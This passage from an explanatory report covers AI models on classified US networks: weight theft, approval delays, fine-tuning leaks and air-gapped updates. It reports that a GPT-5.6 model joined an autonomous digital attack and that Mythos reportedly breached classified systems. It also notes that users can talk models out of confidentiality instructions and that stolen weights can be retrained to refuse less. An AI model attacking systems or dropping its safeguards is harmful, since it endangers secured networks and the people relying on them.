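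Starlight connects 72 Rubin GPUs closely enough to share memory. Together they have about 20 terabytes of it, enough for 19 copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model if nothing else took up space. Each chip reads its memory about five times as fast as Venado's chips do, so a reasoning model can finish its intermediate steps much sooner. But the laboratory does not plan to move Mission into regular classified service until March 2028, sixteen months after Starlight is due. Starlight may begin classified work before the rest of Mission, although the schedule has no separate date for that.

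The money is part of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research at the national laboratories with AI. Seven of the program's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American. In the October 2025 announcement, the laboratory said that buying Mission and Vision depended on future appropriations from Congress.

It is uncertain whether Venado still runs o3. Keating's report of April 2026 names no other model, and the laboratory's publications on Mission that summer compare the new chips with Venado's but don't mention which model Venado runs. OpenAI may have brought in a newer one without announcing it, since neither the company nor the laboratory has to publicize a delivery to a classified site. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August 2026 government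 employees could use GPT-5.6 for unclassified work through an approved version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could offer them the model from its own computers, but somebody would have to make another trip to Los Alamos to give it to weapons scientists.

### Why developers guard their weights

A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers can charge for each request, look for misuse and close a customer's account. It loses all three powers over anyone who steals a copy. In the worked example, a thief would need only a drive and a dozen or so GPUs to run a model that took an enormous computer to train. With some further training, the thief could also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can't undo a theft because it has no way to find and delete every copy.

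In 2024, the research institute RAND published a report on this problem, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs at Level 1 to protection against the most capable states at Level 5. RAND has since written detailed plans for parts of that scale. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organized criminals and dishonest insiders. RAND's researchers think a company could put them in place within six to twelve months.

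For Level 5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends facilities that only run finished models and use data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction. The paper acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make such facilities impractical for most customers, and it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Los Alamos already works under similar restrictions, though its managers adopted them to protect nuclear secrets.

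Secrets and weights can mostly be protected by the same measures, such as a limit on outgoing data. If a facility lets out no more than 1 megabyte per second, which is plenty for written answers, smuggling out the 1.05-terabyte file over that connection would take twelve days of uninterrupted transfer. A guard would have a good chance of noticing. At the speed of a portable drive, the same transfer would take 17.5 minutes. An insider with a drive could avoid the limit, so the laboratory still has to control who can plug equipment into the machine.

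### What changes when a government holds a copy

The delivery gave thieves a second place to look for o3, but probably not an easier one. A spy who wanted o3 in 2025 would more likely have tried OpenAI, a fast-growing company with many connected computers, than a fenced nuclear laboratory. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* relays complaints from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. The Justice Department has also charged a man who worked at OpenAI as an engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted, and neither the charge nor the complaints show that anyone stole weights. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions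 show the program is working.

Los Alamos has a different weakness, because foreign intelligence services would want to get in even if it had no AI model. An agent who had spent years getting close to the weapons data might now find o3 on the same network. Classified networks may also be easier to break into than their reputation suggests. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026)). An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying that Mythos identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Neither account shows that the testers started from outside an air gap or that Venado's network was among the targets. Someone already on the closed network could use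 such weaknesses to reach files they aren't authorized to open, including a model's weights.

Holding a copy of the weights gives the government some independence from OpenAI. The scientists can keep using o3 even if OpenAI retires it from its public service or has an outage. OpenAI also can't switch the model off over the internet, and it has to rely on its contract, the laboratory's guards and its own cleared employees to learn what happens to the weights.

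Getting the copy back would be difficult. Security officers usually treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified computer, so OpenAI's staff could not simply take it home. The laboratory would have to erase the weights itself, including any backups, and OpenAI would need someone with a clearance to confirm the erasure. There is no public information on whether the agreement requires this.

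## Getting a model approved, and how far classified users lag behind

Microsoft installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in May 2024, and the government approved it for wider use about eight months later. Staff can copy a model onto a classified machine in about an hour, so approval can take far longer than the transfer. Meanwhile, AI companies keep releasing newer models to everyone else.

### Who approves a Top Secret system

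Intelligence agencies follow Directive 503, a policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Under the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the head of each agency appoints an authorizing official, normally the agency's chief information officer. This official must be a government employee, so a cloud company can supply evidence but can't grant approval.

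The authorizing official appoints a security assessor, who checks the system's security and privacy safeguards but has no power to approve it. The official then weighs the assessor's findings against the agency's needs, budget and schedule. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions or refuse. Each decision requires written reasons.

A system needs a separate approval at each classification level, but agencies are supposed to accept one another's assessments where they can. If the CIA has assessed a chatbot in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, the National Security Agency (NSA) would normally reuse the results and test only what differs in its own setup, though its authorizing official could require more testing.

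Officials can also save time by delegating decisions to deputies, but only for systems where a breach would do low or moderate harm. A model that reads Top Secret reports probably doesn't qualify, since leaking them could by definition do exceptionally grave damage.

The current version dates from 25 October 2024 and covers every assessment and authorization since then. Microsoft therefore installed GPT-4 under the 2015 version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, and received approval under the current one. The 2015 version replaced the word "accreditation" with "authorization", but people in the industry still use both.

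### Two approvals for Secret information

The Defense Department divides the decision between two officials. One at DISA judges the cloud company's service, and another at the military organization that wants to use it judges the risk to that organization's own work. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A military organization sponsors the service and asks DISA to review it.
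2. An independent assessor tests the service's safeguards.
3. A joint team from DISA and the sponsor checks the evidence, while the company fixes problems and the assessor tests again.
4. A working group comments, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization.
5. The organization that will use the service issues its own authorization and gets permission to connect.

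DISA gives no typical duration for this process. The sponsor has to supply at least two analysts for the joint team, and DISA warns that inexperienced analysts will prolong the review. A provisional authorization also expires, and the company must pass yearly assessments and fix newly found weaknesses within 30, 90 or 180 days to keep it. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's page, dates the latest release of DISA's security guide to December 2025, so some details may have changed.

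DISA authorizes individual services, not companies. AWS has approval for its Secret Region at IL6, but that alone doesn't clear every product AWS might install there. A company that runs its software on another company's approved cloud inherits the cloud's safeguards but still needs approval for the software. It is unclear whether adding a new model to an approved service counts as a routine change or needs a new review.

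The reviewers mainly examine security. They read diagrams of how data moves through the service, the results of scans for known weaknesses, and the company's plan for fixing those weaknesses. This evidence can help them judge whether a spy could steal an analyst's questions, but not whether the model will summarize a report correctly. However, Chappell told DefenseScoop that accreditation also covered how GPT-4 was presented to its users, so the intelligence agencies may have looked at more than security.

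### Installed, authorized and in general use

Announcements often use "available" for any of three separate events. A model is installed when it runs on the classified machines and can answer a test question, authorized when the government approves it, and in general use when ordinary staff have accounts and work with it. For GPT-4, the date general use began is not public.

On a single day, AWS announced that Bedrock was "generally available" in its Top Secret cloud and had authority to operate there. "Generally available" means that any eligible customer can order the product. An agency still had to approve its own use and give its staff access, so analysts may have started using Claude there some time later.

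A contract, such as the Defense Department's May 2026 agreements with eight technology companies, doesn't authorize a model and can come before any of these events. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which a source said that Google had signed a deal for classified use of its models. Earlier reports had described only negotiations over Gemini.

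### Microsoft's approvals

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which its customers use OpenAI's models, was cleared for Top Secret information before it was cleared for Secret. DISA approved the service for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. The Top Secret approval followed in January 2025, and DISA's approval for IL6, which covers Secret information, came in early February. Different officials make these decisions under different rules, so a company doesn't have to get approvals in order from the lowest level to the highest.

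Microsoft announced the IL6 approval on 16 April, more than two months after DISA granted it, so using the announcement date would overstate the delay.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft's Top Secret copy went live 415 days later. Authorization took another 244 to 274 days, depending on which day in January 2025 it was granted. Approval therefore accounts for a little under 40% of the total delay.

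The air gap doesn't explain all of the delay. Even the approvals for unclassified work at Levels 4 and 5 came about a year and a half after GPT-4's release, and the Top Secret approval followed only about four months later. Agencies doing unclassified work, however, had remote access to GPT-4 from June 2023.

### The delays in days

The table counts from the day a developer released each model commercially.

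| Model and classified system | Commercial release | Classified milestone | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | Installed 2 May 2024 | 415 |
| GPT-4, Microsoft Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | Service authorized January 2025 | 659–689 |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | Authorized January 2025 | 233–263 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Amazon Top Secret | 22 October 2024 | Available 13 January 2025 | 83 |
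| o3, Los Alamos | 16 April 2025 | In use by 28 August 2025 | At most 134 |
| Nova Lite, Amazon Secret-East | 3 December 2024 | Available by 22 November 2025 | At most 354 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (government version), Amazon Secret-East | 29 September 2025 | Available by 22 November 2025 | At most 54 |
| OpenAI and xAI models, Maven Smart System | Versions unnamed | In use by 10 September 2026 | Unknown |

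Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a better one that October. AWS says its Top Secret cloud got the "upgraded" one, so the delay was 83 days from the October release. Counting from June would give 207 days, but that release was a different model. Claude had already reached Palantir's Secret environment on 7 November 2024. If that was the June version, the delay there was 140 days.

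The 54-day figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts from that model's release, but AWS calls the model in its Secret region "Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5", a closely related version for government customers.

The delays end at different milestones, so the apparent drop from 415 days to 54 is not a like-for-like comparison. The shortest GPT-4 figure stops at installation, the Claude figures at availability and the o3 figure at a press release. Microsoft was also doing the job for the first time. Two models that arrived in Amazon's Secret region together had delays that differed by 300 days. The approval process can't explain that gap, which arose because Amazon hadn't released a newer version of Nova Lite.

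The sample also leaves out every model that never reached a classified system. It is good evidence that a recent model can reach Secret users in under two months, and that the first attempt took more than a year. It is too small and too mixed to establish a typical delay or to prove that delays are falling.

No public case from 2026 includes both a model version and the date it became available to classified users. The closest is in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that soldiers on Maven, a military data platform made by Palantir, were using newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok. He didn't say which versions or when they arrived.

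Delays are better documented on the unclassified side. In June 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the military's general AI platform would get ChatGPT in early July. It arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing before the release. A former defense official told Defense One that DISA and the NSA take part in such tests, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). This release was for sensitive but unclassified information at Impact Level 5, so a model can wait months for approval even when it doesn't have to cross an air gap.

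### How many releases classified users miss

A delay of 100 days matters more when developers release new models more often. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Kelley reported GPT-5.6 in government use on 4 August 2026. The version number had gone up six steps in 362 days, or about one step every 60 days:

missed releases ≈ delay in days ÷ 60

At that pace, the 415-day wait for GPT-4's installation would equal about seven releases, and the wait for its authorization about eleven. The delay would be at most about two releases for o3, between one and two for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and just under one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

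This overstates the loss somewhat, because a step from one decimal version to the next is usually smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In practice, the loss has been smaller. When GPT-4 went live at Top Secret, OpenAI had already released a cheaper and faster version, GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o followed eleven days later. GPT-5 came out three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3. No newer Sonnet had been released when AWS announced either Claude model for classified work.

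But a model keeps getting older after it arrives. If it comes D days after its release and stays for R days before a replacement, its average age during that time is:

average age = D + R/2

A model that arrives 54 days after its release and stays in use for six months is on average 144 days old during that time. If Venado was still running o3 when Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026, its scientists had a nine-month-old model. How often staff can update the model therefore matters as much as the initial delay.

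### Functions that arrive late

Even a user with the latest model can lack the tools around it. An anonymous US official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed functions missing from GenAI.mil. It had no API access, so programs couldn't send it requests, and the official couldn't build agents there or use it inside an email inbox.

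GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the remark is not evidence about any air-gapped system. The official was also giving a personal estimate and did not describe the tasks. Others have had more success. In July 2026, the platform's task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said an agent his team built with Army cyber staff cut a job from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He was describing his own team's work, and the team also uses other platforms. The official may have lacked access to tools that specialists had.

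ChatGPT's military version started with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions). MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* (2026) reported that the department would add more features over time.

Bedrock also opened in Amazon's Top Secret cloud without its tools for retrieval and agents. Ten months later, AWS said Bedrock in the Secret region included services to run agents, but it didn't list which ones customers could use there.

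Some functions don't work on an air-gapped system. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, its Gemini model could check answers against Google Search to reduce errors, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). An isolated copy of Gemini couldn't do this.

### Speed and caution

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants much faster approval. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). None of the dated cases in the table meets that target, though all of them predate the memo. Hegseth lists authorizations among the "blockers" to remove, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

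His main argument is that the United States is in a race and that a military with old models will fall behind. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave as intended. Michael told Vincent that the lead among AI companies changes every month or even every week, so a military tied to one older model may soon have a second-rate one.

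The race argument is more convincing for some uses than for others. A programmer defending a network against attackers who use the newest models may badly need one too, while someone summarizing routine reports probably loses little by using a slightly older one.

Officials also have good reasons to be cautious. In 2023, three years before Hegseth told officials to speed up approvals, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed five military cloud systems and recommended that officials re-evaluate all five authorizations. It also wanted cloud companies to fix every known weakness or document why the risk was low. The inspectors evidently thought officials had approved systems too easily.

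A bad approval can also harm other agencies. ODNI bases Directive 503 on the principle that on connected systems, a risk one agency accepts is effectively a risk for all of them. An AI model can also create a risk by combining harmless facts into a sensitive one. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical example that Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave to an industry audience. A model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which military units will soon be unready to fight, even if no single document contains that assessment. Broadcom sells security products, but the risk Lee describes is plausible, and a reviewer needs time to consider which records a model should be able to read together.

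Waiting also gives other people time to discover a new model's faults. Kelley noted that GPT-5.6 became available to government employees only weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in an autonomous digital attack. Under a 30-day rule, a model could be on a classified network before such an incident became known, and the developer could not withdraw it over the internet.

The department could save time without giving up the tests. AWS probably had Bedrock under review for its Secret region well before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, because 54 days would be very short for the whole process. If so, most of the work was done by the time the model came out. Officials could get close to Hegseth's target by reviewing a service in advance and then testing each new model as it arrives, which would be much less risky than waiving the review.

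## Adapting a model to secret data

A newly approved model has no information about the secret work of the agency that will use it, because its developer trained it on other data. The agency's staff can paste documents into the model's input or have a search program find and add them. They can also fine-tune the model, or let its developer train a new version on large amounts of classified data. Only fine-tuning and training leave traces of the documents in the weights, and nobody has a reliable way to remove the traces of a single document.

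The table estimates the extra effort for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Method | Extra computing | Extra staff | The weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting documents into the input | None | None | Unchanged |
| Retrieval | A search program and an index on ordinary servers | Engineers who connect document collections and keep access lists current | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | A few GPUs to a few dozen, for hours or days | Cleared specialists who choose examples, run the training and test the result | As secret as the documents; staff repeat the work for each new model |
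| Large-scale training on classified data | Hundreds of GPUs for days or weeks | A larger team, probably with cleared engineers from the developer | As secret as the documents; the developer can't take them back to its own computers |

### Reading without learning

An analyst can paste a report into a static model such as Microsoft's Top Secret GPT-4, and the software holds the text in memory while the model answers. This is the cheapest way to use secret documents, but the analyst has to know which ones to open, and they have to fit into the model's input. A model that accepts 128,000 tokens can take in about 190 pages, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page.

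As Chappell told Manson, a static model can't learn secrets from its users' questions and reveal them later. Suppose an analyst asks whether a certain official in a foreign ministry is still a reliable source. If the model learned from that question, it might give the official's name to someone at another agency who later asked about the ministry. With a static model, the question may still be stored in a chat history or a security log, but an administrator can restrict who opens those files.

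A customer who fine-tunes a copy of GPT-4 on secret documents, as Microsoft allows, gives up that protection for the copy.

### Retrieval from a classified library

Retrieval spares the analyst the search. Software first splits every document in the library into passages. An embedding model such as Amazon's Titan converts them to lists of numbers, which the software stores in an index along with a record of who may read each document. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and discards any that the analyst may not read. The model then receives:

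input = question + relevant passages that this analyst may read

The software must discard forbidden passages before the model receives any input. Instructing the model to keep part of its input confidential is poor protection, since users can often get it to ignore the instruction.

The index is small. For a million documents with ten passages each, and 1,024 four-byte numbers per passage, it takes up:

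10,000,000 passages × 1,024 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 41 gigabytes

With retrieval, a model can use a report that arrived this morning, and the analyst can open the original to check the answer. If an administrator takes someone off a document's access list, the next search can leave that document out of the person's results.

Companies that sell retrieval software recommend this approach. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured, which prepares documents for AI systems, said that analysts retrieve only what their jobs allow, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* The same article quotes Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who sees a trade-off in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tools less useful. Retrieval reduces the risk but can't remove the trade-off,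 because the model has to answer without any report the analyst may not read, even a decisive one.

The permission check also depends on documents being classified correctly. If someone has given a document too low a classification, the search program will show it to people who shouldn't see it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". The department now wants to try using AI to manage classification.

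A document-by-document check also cannot prevent the problem that Broadcom's Garrett Lee described, in which a model combines harmless facts into a sensitive one, because the analyst may be allowed to read every record involved.

### Fine-tuning inside the boundary

An agency can fine-tune a model on, say, 20,000 raw reports paired with the summaries that experienced analysts wrote from them. The model should then follow the agency's format and use its abbreviations without long instructions. Fine-tuning is usually better for teaching such habits than for teaching facts, because facts go out of date and the model can't trace them back to a document.

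It needs more memory than inference does, because the software keeps several extra numbers for each weight to work out the next adjustment. A common setup takes 16 bytes per weight instead of 2:

70 billion weights × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

Adjusting all of the model's weights requires at least 12 of the 96-gigabyte Hopper chips in Venado, while inference requires two. A less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Instead of adjusting a full table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the software might adjust two thin tables of 8,192 by 16. Together these have 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the original 67 million.

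The training itself can be quick. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or about 150,000 pages, would therefore take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Sixteen chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would finish in just under two hours. Cleared staff who know how to choose the examples and test the result are probably scarcer than the chips.

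An agency would normally have to classify the adapted weights at least as highly as the most sensitive document in the training data, so it couldn't send them back to the developer for repairs. An adapter made for one model generally doesn't work on its successor, so the agency has to keep its training examples and train a new adapter when it changes models. If a document should never have been in the training data, the surest remedy is to retrain a clean copy of the model without it.

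It is not publicly known whether any agency has fine-tuned GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud.

### How a secret reaches the wrong cleared user

In an invented example, an intelligence office has 50,000 reports on a Top Secret network with 10,000 users. One report, which only 40 people may open, reveals that a customs clerk in a foreign port photographs arms shipments for the United States. The office fine-tunes a model on all the reports to get better summaries and then offers the model to everyone on the network.

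Training made the words of the customs report slightly more probable in the model's answers. Weeks later, an analyst who is not one of the 40 asks how the United States learns about shipments through that port. The identity service confirms that she may use the network and the model. The model answers that a clerk in the customs office takes photographs. She hasn't opened the report, so no program has checked its access list, and the security log shows an authorized user asking an ordinary question.

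The leak isn't certain. The report was one of 50,000, and models are more likely to reproduce something that appeared many times in their training data. The answer might also be vague or wrong. But a small chance becomes a large one when many people use the model. If each relevant question has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the clerk, and 1,000 users each ask one, the chance of at least one leak is:

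1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With retrieval, the search program would have found the customs report, seen that the analyst was not on its access list and discarded it. The office can't run the same check on the fine-tuned model, because of how training changes each weight:

final weight = original weight + adjustments from all the training documents

Training on the customs report adjusts billions of weights, and training on the other 49,999 reports adjusts the same weights. No one can pick out the weights that hold the clerk's secret and lock them for some users, so the office can only decide who may use the model as a whole.

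To be safe, the office would have to limit the model to people who may read every document in the training data, which can leave very few users. If one file has 40 authorized readers, another has 60 and 15 people are on both lists, only those 15 should use a model trained on both files. The office could instead train a separate adapter for each restricted program and load it only for people in that program, but then it would have to test and replace every adapter separately. It could also filter the clerk's name out of the model's answers, but a filter would easily miss a description such as "a source in the customs office".

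### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The report relied on a defense official who spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment before publication. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the models. The official expected the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, these tasks include identifying targets and analyzing intelligence.

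According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centers, where a copy of a company's model would be combined with the classified data. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see it only in rare cases, and only with a security clearance. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data, according to the same article.

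Because this training would start from a copy of an existing model, it would work much like fine-tuning, but it could use far more data and the companies would be more closely involved. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens instead of 100 million would take 256 Hopper chips about five days. The leading models may be much larger, and engineers usually need several attempts.

Before training models on secret data, the department planned to measure how well they did after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. If the training barely improved the results, the department could drop the plan without having exposed any secrets. But a test of accuracy on satellite images can't show whether a model trained on written reports would reveal a source's name. To test for that, the testers could plant invented secrets in the training data and then try to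 get the model to reveal them.

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, raised the same problem as the customs example. A trained model might reveal an agent's name to members of the military who aren't cleared to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the report. According to daily.dev's summary, experts consider a leak to the public internet manageable but find it harder to control information between military departments with different clearances. An air gap doesn't solve the harder problem, because both departments are inside it.

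MIT Technology Review also pointed out that the plan would bring AI companies into closer contact with classified data. Strict limits on their employees' access would reduce this risk but make it harder for the companies' engineers to diagnose failed training runs.

The objection about leaks is much stronger against one model for the whole military than against a model for a single team whose members are all allowed to read the same files. It is unclear which kind of model the department has in mind, or who would own the trained weights, which would contain both the company's intellectual property and the government's secrets.

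### What has happened since

As of early October 2026, there was no public evidence that any company had started this training. According to Edwards, the department's May agreements with eight companies cover deploying models on classified networks, which doesn't require training them there.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in July that the department had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, which might settle the matter, but none of her ten questions was about training on classified data.

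Suitable sites may become available. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for intelligence work. They might use it only to run finished models. The part of Los Alamos's Mission supercomputer meant for training AI models belongs to the Energy Department, so it is separate from the Pentagon's plan.

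Los Alamos already has people who can train their own models. Before Venado moved to its classified network, a team there trained a model on simulations of materials under load to predict how they break, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). The largest version has 3 billion parameters and covers five materials, including tungsten, steel and an explosive. Some versions with only millions of parameters also worked well, so a laboratory with a narrow scientific problem may not need to adapt a company's large language model.

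Contracts from July 2025 provide some evidence of a milder arrangement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies could receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", meaning test problems drawn from military work. The contracts also mention "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis and other tasks. A company could use such tests to find a model's weaknesses and then improve it with unclassified examples. The government blacked out much of the text, so the contracts neither prove nor rule out training on secret data.

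### Models made for the government

A company can also adapt a model to government work without putting secret data into it. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. A person familiar with the models said they could run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

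Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less often than its public models when handling classified information, and that it better understands intelligence and defense documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. The change in refusals matters because a public chatbot might mistake a document marked Top Secret for a leak and decline to summarize it, which would make the chatbot useless to an analyst whose documents all have such markings. Anthropic says it built the models from customers' feedback and put them through its usual safety tests, but its announcement includes no scores to show how large the differences are.

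Anthropic later said in its lawsuit against the government that it had loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work, according to the journalist Akash Sriram. The company was defending itself against the charge of being too restrictive, so it had a reason to emphasize this.

The data Anthropic used to make Claude Gov is not known. MIT Technology Review called training on classified data "a new development" nine months after Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which suggests that the company hadn't used any classified data to train it. Anthropic's cleared employees could still have told their colleagues in general terms what government users needed. According to AIChief, Anthropic executive Ramasamy stated under oath that he knew of no other AI company that had used cleared staff in development in the same way.

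Amodei claims that Anthropic was also the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. He again leaves out Scale AI, whose Defense Llama was in classified use seven months before Anthropic announced Claude Gov.

Anthropic's competitors made different choices for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. In February 2026, OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its normal restrictions, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). In September, Vincent called the platform's models "government-tuned". OpenAI may have changed its product by then, or the phrase may refer only to settings and instructions around the model.

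The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests, as OpenAI's own account confirms. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was the department's draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but retracted this within hours. The department now says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase. The contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February for classified networks still has a section on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government has redacted the section's entire text.

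## Updating software and models without an internet connection

Staff have to carry every update into an air-gapped system, check it and install it. Google has published instructions for doing this with its air-gapped cloud, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft has published a procedure for its classified regions. In public remarks in 2024, Microsoft's Chappell described installing GPT-4 but not updating it. Amazon has explained in general how Bedrock receives a developer's model, but not how the files reach a classified region. Google's manuals are therefore the best available guide to a routine update, although a classified site may do some things differently.

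### One update from start to finish

Besides its racks of equipment, Google sells a smaller air-gapped appliance. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* gives the steps for the appliance:

1. On a connected laptop, an operator downloads a script from Google together with its digital signature. The laptop runs the script only if the signature is valid, and the script then downloads the update bundle.
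2. The operator copies the script and the bundle to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the air gap. The bundle contains the new software and a list of its components, with a signature for each file.
3. The machine inside checks the signature again and unpacks the files, and the operator confirms the version number.
4. The operator signs in and requests seven separate permissions, such as the right to change the stored software.
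5. A single command starts the upgrade. It first checks that the machine and the storage are ready, then copies the new software into a local store.
6. The same command upgrades the software that manages the system, then its services, the operating systems, the network switch and the storage. It waits for each step to finish before it begins the next.

The local store takes the place of Google's servers. According to Google Cloud's *Artifact Registry overview*, the store holds operating systems, firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and the packaged programs that provide the cloud's services. If it runs out of space during an upgrade, staff have to enlarge and restart it.

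The manual ends with a message that the upgrade has succeeded. The message means only that every step finished, so staff still have to test whether analysts can sign in, open their documents and get sensible answers. The manual has no step for undoing an upgrade. Going back is often hard with ordinary software, because a new version may convert a database into a format the old version can't read. A careful operator makes a full backup before upgrading.

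A model change is easier to undo because the weights are separate files. Staff can keep the old files, give both models the same test questions and return to the old model if the new one does worse. To run this test, they need enough GPUs to hold both models at once, or enough time to load one after the other.

Mirantis, which sells private cloud software, has a similar procedure with one extra precaution. *Update a cluster in an air-gapped environment* describes how staff prepare an offline copy of the new release and then switch off the program that starts updates, so that an update can't begin while files are still arriving. They back up the old release files, transfer the new ones and switch the program on again. The update then starts immediately, and nobody can pause it. The backup would help staff reinstall the old version, but it doesn't include the customer's data. Mirantis still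 labels this procedure a technology preview.

### What checksums and signatures prove

SHA-256, a common way to compute a checksum, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different number, so accidental damage is easy to detect. But an attacker who can replace the file on Google's download site may be able to replace the published checksum too.

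Google Cloud also accepts MD5, an older method. Since 2004, researchers have known how to create two different files with the same MD5 checksum. An outsider can't use this to imitate an update that Google made honestly, because the attacker has to prepare both files. But a dishonest employee at the supplier could prepare both, then submit a harmless file for inspection and a harmful one for delivery. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

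A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The supplier has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to customers:

signature = Sign(private key, checksum of the file)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, checksum of the file, signature)

An attacker who changes an update file can compute a new checksum but can't produce a valid signature without the signer's private key. The site should get the public key by a different route from the update. If both arrive on the same drive, someone who swaps the drive can substitute their own public key and sign an altered update with the matching private key.

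Neither check can show that the software is harmless. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed them, so the signatures were valid. Google's list of components helps a little, because staff can compare it with public lists of vulnerable software before installing anything.

### Getting files across the boundary

A USB drive can carry malicious software into an isolated network and secrets out of it. Organizations therefore commonly use a transfer station, a separate computer where staff scan incoming files, inspect the contents of archives and check signatures. A second person approves the transfer, and both names go into a log.

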